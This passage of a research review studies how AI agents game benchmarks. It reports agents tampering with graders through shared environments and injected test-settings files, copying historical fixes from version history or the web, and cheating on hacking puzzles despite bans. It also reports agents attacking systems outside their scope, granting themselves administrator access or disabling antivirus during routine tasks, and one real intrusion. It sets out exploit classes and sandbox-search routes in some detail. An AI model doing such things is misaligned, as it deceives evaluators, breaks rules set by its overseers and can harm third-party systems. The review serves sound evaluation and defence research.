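Yet all three report exactly 3,632 hacks. The two later papers also report that these came from 4,848 passing runs, which is the sum of the hacks and honest solutions in the original dataset. The same set of hacks can't come from 331, 323 and 409 environments, so the rule for counting an environment must have changed. The highest total, 409, is larger than the 395 tasks that entered the second stage. It may include hacks from the first stage, or tasks that appear in more than one benchmark, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell. The safest figure to use is 331, because it matches the search that Bercovich and colleagues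 describe and comes with a count for each benchmark.

Models find more exploits when they are stronger or can read the grading script, so none of these totals is an upper limit. Zeng and colleagues selected 102 Terminal Bench tasks with known honest solutions and gave each model three attempts to hack each task. Without access to the grading script, Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked 37.3% of the tasks at least once, GPT-5.6 Sol hacked 68.6% and Claude Opus 5 hacked 87.3%. When they could read the script, all three hacked more than 95%.

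### Flaws that expose a whole benchmark

Terminal Wrench collects flaws in individual tasks. BenchJack, the auditing system that scored almost perfectly on nine of ten benchmarks, mostly exploited flaws in the infrastructure shared by all of a benchmark's tasks.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack around a coding agent that works in three steps. It first maps how the benchmark runs and scores the agent being tested, and where the grader handles anything that agent controls. It then looks for eight kinds of flaw that the researchers identified from past incidents. Finally, it writes an exploit and refines it to score as many points as possible without solving any tasks. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only the information and actions available to a model in a normal run.

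The eight kinds of flaw are:

- the agent and the grader share an environment
- the answers are within the agent's reach
- the grader executes something the agent supplied
- the agent's output can mislead a language model acting as judge
- the grader accepts loosely matching text
- the scoring logic has gaps
- the grader trusts the output of untrusted code
- the agent has more permissions than it needs

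BenchJack found 219 flaws across the ten benchmarks, which cover software engineering, web browsing, desktop use and other areas. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. The number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of how exploitable a benchmark is, since one flaw in the shared machinery can give an agent more points than flaws in dozens of individual tasks. Shared environments and misplaced trust in output were the most common ways to get a high score, and each contributed to high scores on four of the ten benchmarks. AgentBench was the only benchmark where the exploit worked on fewer than 90% of tasks, because its tasks are so varied.

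SWE-bench Verified's grading script is exploitable because of a small oversight. Before running the tests, the script restores specified test files but leaves other files that the agent has added. The testing framework automatically loads certain settings files, so an agent can add one that changes the result reported for each test, however good the tests are. An exploit of this kind also worked on almost all of the original SWE-Bench Pro, whose maintainers have since moved grading to a clean container.

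Bercovich and colleagues count 14 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 as hackable, while Wang and colleagues report an exploit that works on nearly all of the 89 tasks they audited. These results are compatible because the exploits in Terminal Wrench are specific to individual tasks, whereas BenchJack exploited the environment that the agent and the verifier share. An estimate of what share of a benchmark is hackable therefore needs to specify which kind of exploit it counts.

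BenchJack could also study the grading code before writing its exploit. An agent in a normal run could take the same actions, but it would first have to find the flaw, usually without seeing that code.

### What a separate grading environment would fix

If the agent can tamper with the grader, an obvious remedy is to run the grader somewhere else. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examined how far this helps, using 456 hand-labelled trajectories, 69% of which contain reward hacking.

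The 69% isn't an estimate of how often agents cheat, because nothing in the researchers' procedure makes the runs they labelled representative. They had access to more than 31,000 public runs but labelled only a small selection, fixing the version of each task and keeping runs with complete records. The person who contributed a run proposed a label for it, and three annotators then reviewed it.

SkillsBench and ClawsBench provided 31,482 of the public runs but only 73 of the labelled trajectories. The other 383 came from the automated checks that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 3 run on their tasks. The collection also mixes spontaneous hacks with elicited ones. For both reasons, it can show how hacks work but not how common they are.

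Zheng and colleagues divided the failures into seven types, then checked which of the recorded exploits each of six standard precautions would have made impossible on its own. Grading in a separate environment was by far the most effective. It would have blocked the exploits in 82–95% of the affected tasks for four of the types: seeing protected information, altering trusted files, adding something extra to the submission, and tampering with the source of the reward. For protected information, hiding the verifier's files until grading begins would have achieved most of the same benefit.

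Two types of failure remained under all six precautions: graders that award marks when something goes wrong during grading, and graders whose criterion doesn't capture the task, like the one that a virtual display's query tool could satisfy. Moving such a grader to another machine doesn't change what it accepts.

Isolation can also fail when the submission contains the attack. In one Terminal-Bench 3 task, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each proof. The grader ran in isolation and rebuilt the project from scratch, but the agent's file included a setting that turned off the check the grader relied on, so an invalid proof earned full marks.

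Hacking also often begins late in the labelled trajectories. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, after some legitimate work, and the median first success came at 76%. This timing is consistent with an agent getting stuck and then looking for a shortcut, but it is weak evidence about why agents hack because some of the hacks were elicited.

Some hacking attempts targeted weaknesses that the verifier didn't have. Zheng and colleagues couldn't match 43% of the hacking episodes to a known enabling condition. In roughly half of those, the agent had relied on a feature of its workspace that the verifier never used.

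### Opportunity and temptation

The hacks in Terminal Wrench were all elicited, so the dataset shows which exploits are possible but not how many of them an agent with ordinary instructions would use. The honest runs in the dataset don't show this either, because the researchers kept only the successful, legitimate ones.

The models responded differently to the instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly in 42% of its runs, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude's higher rate might reflect reluctance to cheat, greater skill at the tasks or less skill at finding exploits, but the counts don't separate these explanations.

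Agents may also leave a working exploit unused. Zhong and colleagues gathered public reports of eight ways to hijack Terminal Bench's grading environment. When they described one to Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked it to carry out the attack, it passed the verifier in about half of its attempts. But people had discovered all eight, and Zhong and colleagues state that agents had not exploited them in the wild.

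The best-known evidence of spontaneous hacking comes from METR's *Recent frontier models are reward hacking*, published in June 2025. Zhong and colleagues cite its finding that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Nobody told o3 to cheat, and the flaws were accidents in how the tasks measured success. Some hacks involved inspecting the running program's internal state, and others involved replacing parts of the code that measured the result. Wang and colleagues describe the same work as showing that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet hack in more than 30% of evaluation runs, which is too broad because the figure covers only o3 on RE-Bench.

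A small replication suggests that the rate can be very different on a single task. In a one-week project from December 2025, published by BlueDot, o3 hacked in all ten of its runs on RE-Bench's training-optimisation task, according to a language model acting as judge. Clearer instructions to train a model and not copy the reference one made no difference. A one-line warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the count to three in ten. The exact rates are uncertain with so few runs, but the drop is large and consistent with Roth and colleagues' finding that a ban reduces hacking without ending it.

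Spontaneous hacks also appear when training rewards them. Zhong and colleagues cite 82 out of 250 runs in which CUDA-L1, a system trained to speed up code for graphics processors, started its work where KernelBench's timer didn't cover it. Nobody had planted this flaw either. But the training rewarded speed as the timer measured it, so the figure shows what a model can learn from a faulty grader and is a poorer guide to how a finished model behaves when it first encounters one.

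Evidence from newer models is harder to interpret. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) report in *Incident-Arena* that an agent ran code on the grading machine by exploiting a flaw in the environment of an earlier version of their benchmark. They also used agents instructed to hack when checking the quality of their tasks, so the agent may not have done this spontaneously.

In the finished benchmark, agents must repair 20 broken but running software systems. Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 trials with ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and had GPT-6 Astra score each run for suspicious behaviour. They found attempts at reward hacking by every model. However, their lowest threshold for an "attempt" includes actions such as searching for solution files, and most of the actions that met it had no effect on the outcome. A higher threshold is meant to identify deliberate strategies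 for passing the checks, such as a temporary recovery in place of a lasting repair. Such strategies are difficult to distinguish from mistakes, since an agent may believe that its temporary repair will last. Fu and colleagues also compared different judge models and found poor agreement in some cases.

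## Can historical security vulnerabilities serve as temptations?

A security vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software should prevent, such as reading another user's files. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically tests open-source programs, has found more than 13,000 of them since 2016, and the CVE catalogue lists many more. These records look like a promising source of natural traps because the flaws arose by accident in software that people used, and because breaking into a system is easier to recognise as misconduct than submitting an overly simple solution.

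Whether a vulnerability can tempt an agent depends on the assignment. Suppose an agent has to summarise a document, but the server denies it access. If the agent got the document by exploiting an old security hole in the server, it would be taking an illegitimate shortcut. But if its task were to find a way into the server, exploiting the hole would be a legitimate way to do it.

In published benchmarks that include vulnerabilities, the agent's assigned task is almost always to find, exploit or fix them. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) has agents find, trigger and patch 920 real vulnerabilities from 139 projects. *AgentXploit* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents search a vulnerable program for a way to attack it, without seeing the CVE number or any description of the flaw. As of December 2026, no public benchmark appears to use catalogued CVEs as shortcuts that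 agents could come across during normal coding work.

### How researchers rebuild an old vulnerability

The security benchmarks do show what reproducing an old vulnerability requires. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 projects, all found by OSS-Fuzz. This service feeds random inputs to a program, saves any input that triggers a vulnerability and later checks whether the developers have fixed it. OSS-Fuzz tracks each project by day, so the researchers had to work out which of a day's commits contained the fix. They repeatedly halved the list until they reached the first commit at which the saved input no longer triggered the vulnerability.

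The agent gets the version just before that commit and a short description of the flaw, which GPT-4.1 rewrote from the developers' message. It has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The researchers built the program with sanitizers, which are checks that stop it and print an error report when it misuses memory. An input succeeds if it crashes the version before the fix but not the version after it. This is the logic of SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests in reverse, and the evaluator doesn't have to write a separate test for each flaw.

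*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task. The agent receives an input that triggers a known flaw and has to develop it into a working attack that runs code with privileges the agent shouldn't have. The 898 vulnerabilities come from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel, and V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser.

Sanitizers stop a program at the first memory error, before an attack can go further, so the researchers had to rebuild the OSS-Fuzz programs without them. Some builds failed because old components were missing or didn't work with newer tools. Of 403 candidate flaws in V8, 185 made it into the benchmark.

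ExploitGym checks success in two stages. The agent must first retrieve the target's flag, a secret string it can read only by gaining the forbidden privileges. An AI judge then examines the trajectory to see whether the agent used the intended vulnerability, and rejects the attempt if the agent used an easier flaw or reproduced a published attack.

### Routes that nobody had listed

Both benchmarks turned up flaws that their builders didn't know about. In CyberGym, 759 of the agents' inputs crashed programs that were supposed to be fixed. Of these, 35 also crashed the latest version, and they led the researchers to nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, which had existed for an average of at least 969 days. In 18 other cases, the developers' original patch turned out to be incomplete. (The paper's introduction gives ten and 17, but its detailed analysis gives nine and 18, which also fit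 the totals in the abstract.)

The incomplete patches had made the verifier too strict. An agent could trigger the right flaw and still fail, because the patched version crashed too. Wang, Shi and colleagues replaced those versions with later ones in which the flaw was fully fixed. The agents weren't cheating, since they found the extra flaws inadvertently and got no credit for them.

In ExploitGym, counting flags captured without the intended vulnerability would have changed the scores. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the intended vulnerability for only 120 of them. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 and used the intended one for 157. The researchers read the trajectories and found that the agent had usually come across a more powerful flaw close to the one it was studying. More rarely, the agent decided that the intended flaw couldn't be exploited and looked for a new one.

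These 159 wins probably shouldn't be called reward hacking. A grader that checked only the flag would have credited the agents with exploiting a flaw they hadn't used. But a real attacker uses whatever works, and Wang, Schiller and colleagues treat the agents' use of other routes as an important sign of capability. Unless a rule clearly limits the agent to one flaw, taking a different route is closer to initiative than to dishonesty.

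Some shortcuts in CVE-Bench are easier to judge. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), this benchmark uses web-application vulnerabilities with severity scores of at least 9.0 and requires a specific result, such as logging in as an administrator. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang explain in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that they revised the benchmark after an agent running on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model, kept solving a complex task. The agent was supposed to make the web application contact a forbidden server, but it contacted the server itself and passed because the grader checked only whether the server had been contacted.

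In nine other tasks, the grader searched a database log for a certain instruction without checking that the database had carried it out. Fixing this lowered agents' success rates by up to 32.5%, while fixing the forbidden server problem, which affected three tasks, lowered them by up to 10%. One of the real applications had several catalogued vulnerabilities in the same version, so Zhu and colleagues had to lock parts of it to keep the tasks separate.

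The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found similar behaviour when it searched its old evaluation records. Hamin and Edelman reported in November 2025 that at least 4.8% of runs on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench had succeeded through cheating, compared with 0.3% on a set of hacking puzzles called Cybench. The agents that cheated on CVE-Bench had knocked the target server offline by generic means instead of exploiting a particular flaw. CAISI also found that several models had used the same loopholes in the same few tasks, so the rate depends heavily on which tasks an evaluator includes.

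### Cheating when the task is to hack

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, July 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, is the most detailed study of cheating in this field. It tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty puzzles from Cybench. These are "capture-the-flag" puzzles from hacking competitions, not historical CVEs. Many have published solutions, and the agents could search the web. Each model attempted each puzzle once under each of three prompts, for 1,518 runs in total.

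An AI judge and a pattern-matching program audited every run, and a human reviewer settled the remaining disagreements. The researchers counted a run as cheating if the agent looked up the puzzle's solution online or searched the test's own files and systems for the flag. They excluded one faulty batch of 23 runs from the results.

| Prompt | Runs with a cheating attempt | Passes that involved cheating | Runs solved without cheating |
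|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of cheating | 33.0% | 78 of 210 (37.1%) | 26.1% |
| Cheating forbidden | 18.6% | 30 of 204 (14.7%) | 36.0% |
| Cheating forbidden, with a list of banned actions and a threat of failure | 8.5% | 11 of 185 (5.9%) | 34.4% |

The 37.1% figure is good evidence that web access inflates scores, but weaker evidence that models are willing to do what they know is forbidden. Almost all the cheating under the first prompt was web search, a tool the agents had been given and that the prompt did not restrict. A human competitor might consider it obvious that looking up the answer defeats the purpose, but these agents broke no stated rule.

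The other two prompts, which forbid cheating, test that willingness more directly. Most models cheated much less under them. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 65.2% of the puzzles when nothing forbade it and on none under the strictest prompt. With the milder ban, its honest solutions rose from eight to 20, so it had apparently been looking up answers to puzzles it could solve. Eight models still passed at least one puzzle by cheating under the strictest prompt. In seven runs, the model referred to the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

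The bans reduced web searches but not searches of the test's own systems. Runs with a forbidden web search fell from 161 under the first prompt to 25 under the strictest, while runs that probed the test's systems went from 15 to 20. Seven models that hadn't probed these systems under the first prompt did so under the strictest one. A ban may push some agents towards other shortcuts, but with only one run per puzzle, a difference of up to four puzzles for any one model could be chance. Kouremetis (2026) writes in a blog post on the study that the prompts backfired on four models, but the full paper concludes that such increases can't be distinguished from noise.

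The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking tasks with rules and a defined scope. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model tested tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

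Some of these agents attacked computers that weren't the target, including the one they were running on. This comes closer to using a vulnerability as a shortcut, because the rules prohibited attacking those systems. In one task, which a configuration mistake had made impossible, a model tried so persistently to get into AISI's evaluation systems that it set off a security alert. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports a real intrusion into the company's systems by an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI (2026) traced the intrusion to its own models during an internal test on ExploitGym.

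How much this reveals about ordinary work is debatable. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American. Her objection weakens the inference from hacking tasks to other work, because an agent told to break into one machine has more reason to treat breaking in as part of the job than an agent told to fix a date format. The objection doesn't excuse breaking a stated rule, and it applies little to a model that looks up the answer to a puzzle.

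### When the assignment has nothing to do with security

A few experiments put a vulnerability beside an ordinary task, though none uses catalogued CVEs. *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (2026), by the security company Irregular, describes a simulated corporate network where agents did routine office work. The prompts never mentioned hacking or security. In one scenario, an agent had to retrieve a document from the company's internal wiki but was denied access. It studied the wiki's source code, found a weakness in the login system and gave itself administrator access. In another, an agent responsible for backups switched off the server's antivirus protection because it was blocking a download.

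Irregular reports offensive behaviour of this kind in "a meaningful fraction of runs". However, the agents were under some pressure, because their prompts contained common motivational phrases, such as telling them that the task was urgent and that they should find a way past errors. In the wiki scenario, a second agent was in charge and would not accept being denied access as a reason for failing. These are plausible working conditions, but they make it hard to tell how much of the behaviour came from the model and how much from the instructions.

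Truffle Security's *LLM Safety Tests* has a simpler design, with 30 mock company websites that each have a planted vulnerability exposing the database. The agent receives an innocent request to find an article, but the article is hidden and the agent can get it only by exploiting the vulnerability. This design meets several of the conditions for measuring propensity, because the shortcut works and using it leaves clear evidence. But as in ImpossibleBench, the agent has no honest way to succeed.

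The clearest case with an unplanted flaw is an anecdote. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that an Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a fitness class that was sold out. The assistant found a security flaw in the booking system and used it to reserve classes months beyond the normal limit. Nobody had set this up as a test, so a planted flaw or an artificial setting can't explain the assistant's behavior. The anecdote doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many assistants found a similar flaw and didn't exploit it.

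### Why catalogued vulnerabilities make awkward traps

A vulnerability works as a shortcut only if exploiting it is easier than doing the task, and many historical flaws don't meet this condition. In ExploitGym's main experiment, which ran with standard defences switched off, Claude Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of 898 tasks within two hours, and its successes took 55 minutes on average. When the researchers repeated those 157 tasks with the defences on, it succeeded in 45. An agent that can fix an ordinary bug in ten minutes has little reason to try something so slow and uncertain. Stronger models have appeared since, so more of these flaws may now be easy to exploit. Simple web vulnerabilities were probably always better candidates than memory errors.

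Old software can also look out of place. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes 20 rebuilt CVEs, including one in the CouchDB database. The researchers had planned to use CouchDB 2.1.0 but found no published image of a vulnerable 2.x release, so they used 1.6.1. The version hardly matters in a hacking benchmark, but in an ordinary coding task an agent might notice such an old component in an otherwise modern project and suspect a test. Plenty of organisations run outdated software, so an old version doesn't prove that the task is a test. But it may also remind the model of a published attack, much as an old bug report can remind it of the published fix.

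Cyber safeguards also complicate these tests because they can make a model look honest. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default safety filters on, the filters blocked every attempt at exploitation, 88.2% of them before the agent had used any tools. The main experiments ran with such filters off, under special arrangements with the AI companies, but GPT-5.4 still refused 36 times and GLM-5.1 refused 23 times. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged the flaw impossible to exploit.

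In a test of temptation, all of these runs would count as not cheating. If a filter blocks an attack, the evaluator can't tell whether the model would otherwise have cheated, and a model that gives up may only lack skill. A refusal is more informative, but it may reflect training against hacking in particular rather than a general reluctance to take shortcuts, so the same model might still copy an answer file. Turning the filters off removes one of these explanations, but then the evaluator is no longer testing the product customers use.

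Publishing the tasks also carries risks. CyberGym includes only vulnerabilities that developers had patched at least three months earlier, and its researchers withhold the inputs that trigger newly found flaws until a patch is available or 90 days have passed. These precautions suit a benchmark whose tasks contain an input that crashes a program, but a trap needs more than a crashing input. The evaluator has to know that the shortcut works, and the surest evidence is a working attack. Wang, Schiller and colleagues don't have one for every task and acknowledge that some of the flaws they use may be impossible to exploit.

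A collection of working attacks would be useful to anyone targeting unpatched systems. Evaluators can keep such tasks private, as CAISI does with part of its version of CVE-Bench, but then outsiders can't check whether a low rate of cheating means that agents avoided the shortcut or that it never worked.

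## What do agents do when the historical fix is within reach?

An old bug is simpler to use as a trap than an old vulnerability. The evaluator already knows that copying the historical fix works, because the project adopted it and it passes the tests, and publishing the task doesn't help anyone attack unpatched systems. The evaluator also doesn't have to plant a shortcut. A benchmark built from historical fixes can only include bugs that somebody has fixed, so every task has an answer, and the agent may be able to find a copy of it.

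Reports from model developers show that agents can find copies of the fix in many places. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents, a model found the fix for a Django bug in the project's version history. On other tasks, it copied the missing code from a build folder or from a second copy of the source in a parallel directory. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), leftover files can contain the answer if the people preparing a task build the project with the reference patch applied. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), agents with internet access downloaded the original project's source code from GitHub or as part of the published package.

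Agents often copy openly. In one run from *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the later commit that fixed the Django bug it was working on, saw that the current code lacked the change and concluded that it needed to implement it. Its patch matched the original, including the explanatory comments. In *SWE-Journey* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had to write a module for Ansible, a tool for managing servers. It found the published module, copied it into the project and passed all three fail-to-pass tests.

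### A leak that kept coming back

The problem became widely known in 2025, when Jacob Kahn reported on SWE-bench's public issue tracker that agents could read future versions of a repository during evaluation. SWE-bench's maintainers then removed the later history from their sandboxes and cleaned them further in early 2026.

At that stage, few agents seem to have benefited from the leak. CAISI searched its records of five models that had each attempted 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks once with internet access. It found only two successful runs in which the agent had looked up newer code, both by o3. Claude Opus 4 had viewed some later commits, but never the fix for the bug it was working on. CAISI's search tool may have missed other cases.

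Newer benchmarks still had the weakness that was repaired in SWE-bench. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) found it when it began testing models on SWE-Bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the original setup only rewound the repository, so agents could find fixes in its history or get them over the network. CAIS now hides the real history until grading and blocks GitHub's main addresses, but warns that stronger models may find ways around this.

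SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine languages other than Python, leaked later commits to agents. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, found that the sandbox-cleaning code removed these commits only from Python projects. They tested eight models before and after removing the commits, with the internet blocked both times. No model scored higher after the removal. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6's by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0. Each score comes from a single run of the benchmark, so the smaller drops could be noise.

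### Cursor's audit of Claude Opus 4.8

A drop in score shows that the leak mattered, but not how often agents used it. Finding that out requires reading the trajectories. In 2026, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built an AI agent to do this. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how this agent examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort on SWE-Bench Pro. The auditing agent saw each task description and trajectory, but not whether the run had passed, and judged whether the model had retrieved the known answer.

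In 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the fix. In 57% of all runs, it found the accepted change or the corrected file online and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the repository's history, which was still there because Cursor used sandboxes that predated SWE-bench's repair. One agent found a web page that displayed the benchmark's hidden tests and reference patches. Another obtained hidden tests and wrote the exact error message they expected into its code.

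Cursor then repeated the benchmarks with both routes closed. It replaced each repository's history with a single commit until grading, and blocked all internet access except to package registries. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The drops on SWE-bench Multilingual were smaller:

| Model, at its highest listed effort setting | Normal setup | Isolated setup | Drop in points |
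|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |

Jain concludes that reward hacking is far more common in newer models. The Claude figures fit this, but the GPT figures don't, as Jain acknowledges. More importantly, a drop in score is a poor measure of how often a model looks up answers. Opus 4.8 passed about 55% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks with a retrieved fix, yet isolation lowered its score by only 14 points. It could evidently pass most of those tasks without looking anything up, although it may have remembered some of the fixes from training. A model that constantly looked up answers it didn't need would show hardly any drop, so Opus 4.6's tiny drop doesn't prove that it rarely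 looked.

The drop could also overstate cheating, because isolation blocks honest uses of the web, such as reading documentation. It also might not reflect all cheating, since the registries that stayed open may offer newer releases that contain the fix.

In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) separately measured the leak in SWE-Bench Pro's version history and found that it inflated the affected models' scores by up to 6.9%. Such figures are hard to compare across studies because they depend partly on the prompts. Gupta and colleagues urged Claude models to use their tools a lot, with targets such as 50 or 100 calls per task. Jain notes that hacking attempts became more frequent when Cursor told a model to keep working without stopping.

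Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, because its tool competes with those of Anthropic and OpenAI and it promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative to public ones. However, it also reported that its own model, Composer, had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, and it says Composer's normal score there isn't reliable. A bigger weakness is that an AI agent made all the judgements behind the 63% figure, and Jain reports no human check of them.

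### Closing the network, or asking for original work

Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, did check some of their judgements by hand. Unlike Cursor's experiment, theirs also distinguished what agents try to get from what they actually get. They tested three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE, running each task three times in each of four settings. The internet was on or off, and the prompt was either the ordinary one or a version that also asked for an original solution. The researchers had removed all later commits from the sandboxes, so agents couldn't find the fix in the local history.

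Three AI judges read each trajectory and decided by majority vote whether the agent had attempted a shortcut and whether the information had helped. They looked for downloads of the project's newer code, searches of the local history for later commits, searches elsewhere on the disk, and code that the agent said it was reconstructing from memory. The results for SWE-bench Multilingual were as follows, with the share of runs containing an attempt first and the share containing a successful one second:

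| Model | Internet on | Internet off | Internet on, original work requested | Internet off, original work requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.7% / 43.8% | 58.7% / 25.2% | 14.2% / 6.0% | 13.7% / 6.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.7% / 71.2% | 83.3% / 23.9% | 9.8% / 4.2% | 9.4% / 4.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 90.1% / 79.2% | 91.0% / 34.0% | 13.8% / 8.9% | 13.2% / 8.7% |

Switching off the internet hardly changed how many runs contained an attempted shortcut, but far fewer attempts succeeded. Nearly all the remaining successes came from memory, which no sandbox can block. Excluding memory, at most 0.3% of runs with the internet off contained a successful shortcut.

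Turning off the internet changed where the agents looked. GLM-5.3-Flash searched the local history in 31.3% of its runs with the internet off, up from 18.2% with it on, and tried other routes, such as searching the disk, in 37.2%, up from 20.3%. The other two models shifted in the same direction. Agents therefore do some of the more intrusive searching in a sealed sandbox because they can't use the internet.

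DeepSWE's tasks are original, so there is usually no published fix to find, but the agents still looked for one. When the agents had internet access, the judges found attempts in 55.5–89.1% of runs and successes in only 6.2–17.4%. Without access, two of the models had no successes, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash was judged to have succeeded in 24.0% of its runs by using its memory, more than its 17.4% with access. It seems unlikely that a model could remember the answers to original tasks so often. It may have recalled related code from the same projects, or the judges may have been wrong, since they disagreed with one another about success in a quarter of these runs.

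The originality instruction had a much larger effect on attempts than closing the network did. With it, no model made an attempt in more than 14.2% of its runs on SWE-bench Multilingual or 10.3% on DeepSWE. Besides asking for original work, the instruction listed the forbidden sources, including memory and local caches, ruled out looking "for reference", and warned that a solution found this way would be discarded even if correct. In this it resembles the strictest prompt in Kouremetis and colleagues' study of hacking puzzles. Ludwig and colleagues didn't test the parts of the instruction separately, so we can't tell which parts produced the effect.

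Judging by the scores, the instruction did not make the agents worse at honest work. On SWE-bench Multilingual with the internet off, adding it left GLM-5.3-Flash's score almost unchanged and raised the other two models' scores by about two points. With the internet on, it lowered the models' scores by 7 to 13 points, to about what they were with the internet off and the ordinary prompt. GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, scored 87.7% with the internet on, 75.1% with it off, and 75.3% with it on and the instruction added. Turning off the internet and adding the instruction lowered scores by about the same amount, which suggests that the lost points came from looked-up fixes.

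Two of the researchers also read 400 of Qwen's runs themselves, covering 100 tasks in each of the four settings. They gave priority to tasks where the results had differed between settings, so the sample isn't representative, but it supports the main finding. With the internet on, they found attempts in 91 of the 100 runs with the ordinary prompt and 33 of 100 with the originality instruction.

The same check makes some of the smaller numbers look doubtful. In those 100 runs with the internet on and the instruction added, the AI judges found ten successful shortcuts, while the humans found 33. The instruction probably didn't come as close to eliminating successful shortcuts as Ludwig and colleagues claim. With the internet off and the ordinary prompt, humans and judges agreed about success in 70% of runs, though two raters with the same habits would agree in about 60% by chance. Most supposed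 successes in that setting depend on memory, and it is difficult to judge from a trajectory whether a model remembered something or worked it out. (The three judges were also the same three models as the agents, which may not have helped.)

### Searching where there is nothing to find

The 20 tasks that Gui selected from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM go further than Ludwig and colleagues' sandbox. They come from a private collection, so the agents had no public benchmark to recognise. The agents had to study the code and propose a fix, and could read files but not change them. Nine models attempted each task three times: Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, and eight from the DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, MiMo and MiniMax families. Gui left out GPT models because they didn't work with his software.

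Gui sorts the attempts into three levels of severity. At the lowest level, an agent uses ordinary version-control features to look for commits made after the base commit, or tries to fetch the fix from the project's website. At the middle level, it searches the repository's internal storage for commits that no branch points to. At the highest, it leaves the repository and searches the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the source or the hidden tests, or probes the sandbox's boundaries.

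A run by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash went through all three. It had to fix a bug in Linux's networking code that left structures behind when a module was unloaded. It first searched the disk for another copy of the kernel source, then looked for later commits in the location the repository had been copied from. It then searched the repository's internal storage for unattached commits, tried to reach the kernel's website and searched the system's package cache. It found nothing, gave up the search and settled on its own plan. In another run, GLM-5.3-Flash remembered that FFmpeg's developers had fixed the bug, tried to download their version, confirmed that the connection was down, and then worked out a fix by analysing the code.

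The models differed a lot. On the ten tasks from FFmpeg and LLVM, both MiniMax models made attempts on nine, and five other models made attempts on four to six. Kimi K2.7's only recorded action on these tasks was to query the installed packages on one of them, which Gui regards as normal work because the task was to repair FFmpeg's build system. Claude Opus 4.8's only recorded action across all 20 tasks was the same harmless query. A task counts if the model tried something at least once in three runs, so these results can't be compared directly with the percentages in the other studies. The highest level also includes actions such as listing installed libraries, which an honest agent might do for other reasons, and evaluators disagree about where to draw the line.

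Gui also reports that agents search for the answer more on harder tasks. He measures difficulty by how much the reward varied between repeated attempts at the same task. On an LLVM task where this spread was 1.025, seven of the eight non-Claude models searched for the answer, but only two did on one where it was 0.698. No model searched on the two simplest-looking tasks, correcting an email address and adding a file type to a list.

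The link is plausible, and it fits Roth and colleagues' finding that harder puzzles led to more hacking. But a task that agents always fail would also have a low spread, so the measure identifies tasks with uncertain outcomes, which isn't quite the same as identifying hard ones. Gui also chose all 20 tasks to be hard enough to trigger reward hacking, so the study can't show how often agents hack on ordinary work.

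### Is it a habit from training?

Gui argues that looking for the fix is a learned shortcut. If reinforcement learning environments leak the answer, training rewards a model for finding it, and the model may keep searching afterwards even where there is nothing to find. This would explain why models search so persistently in a sealed sandbox.

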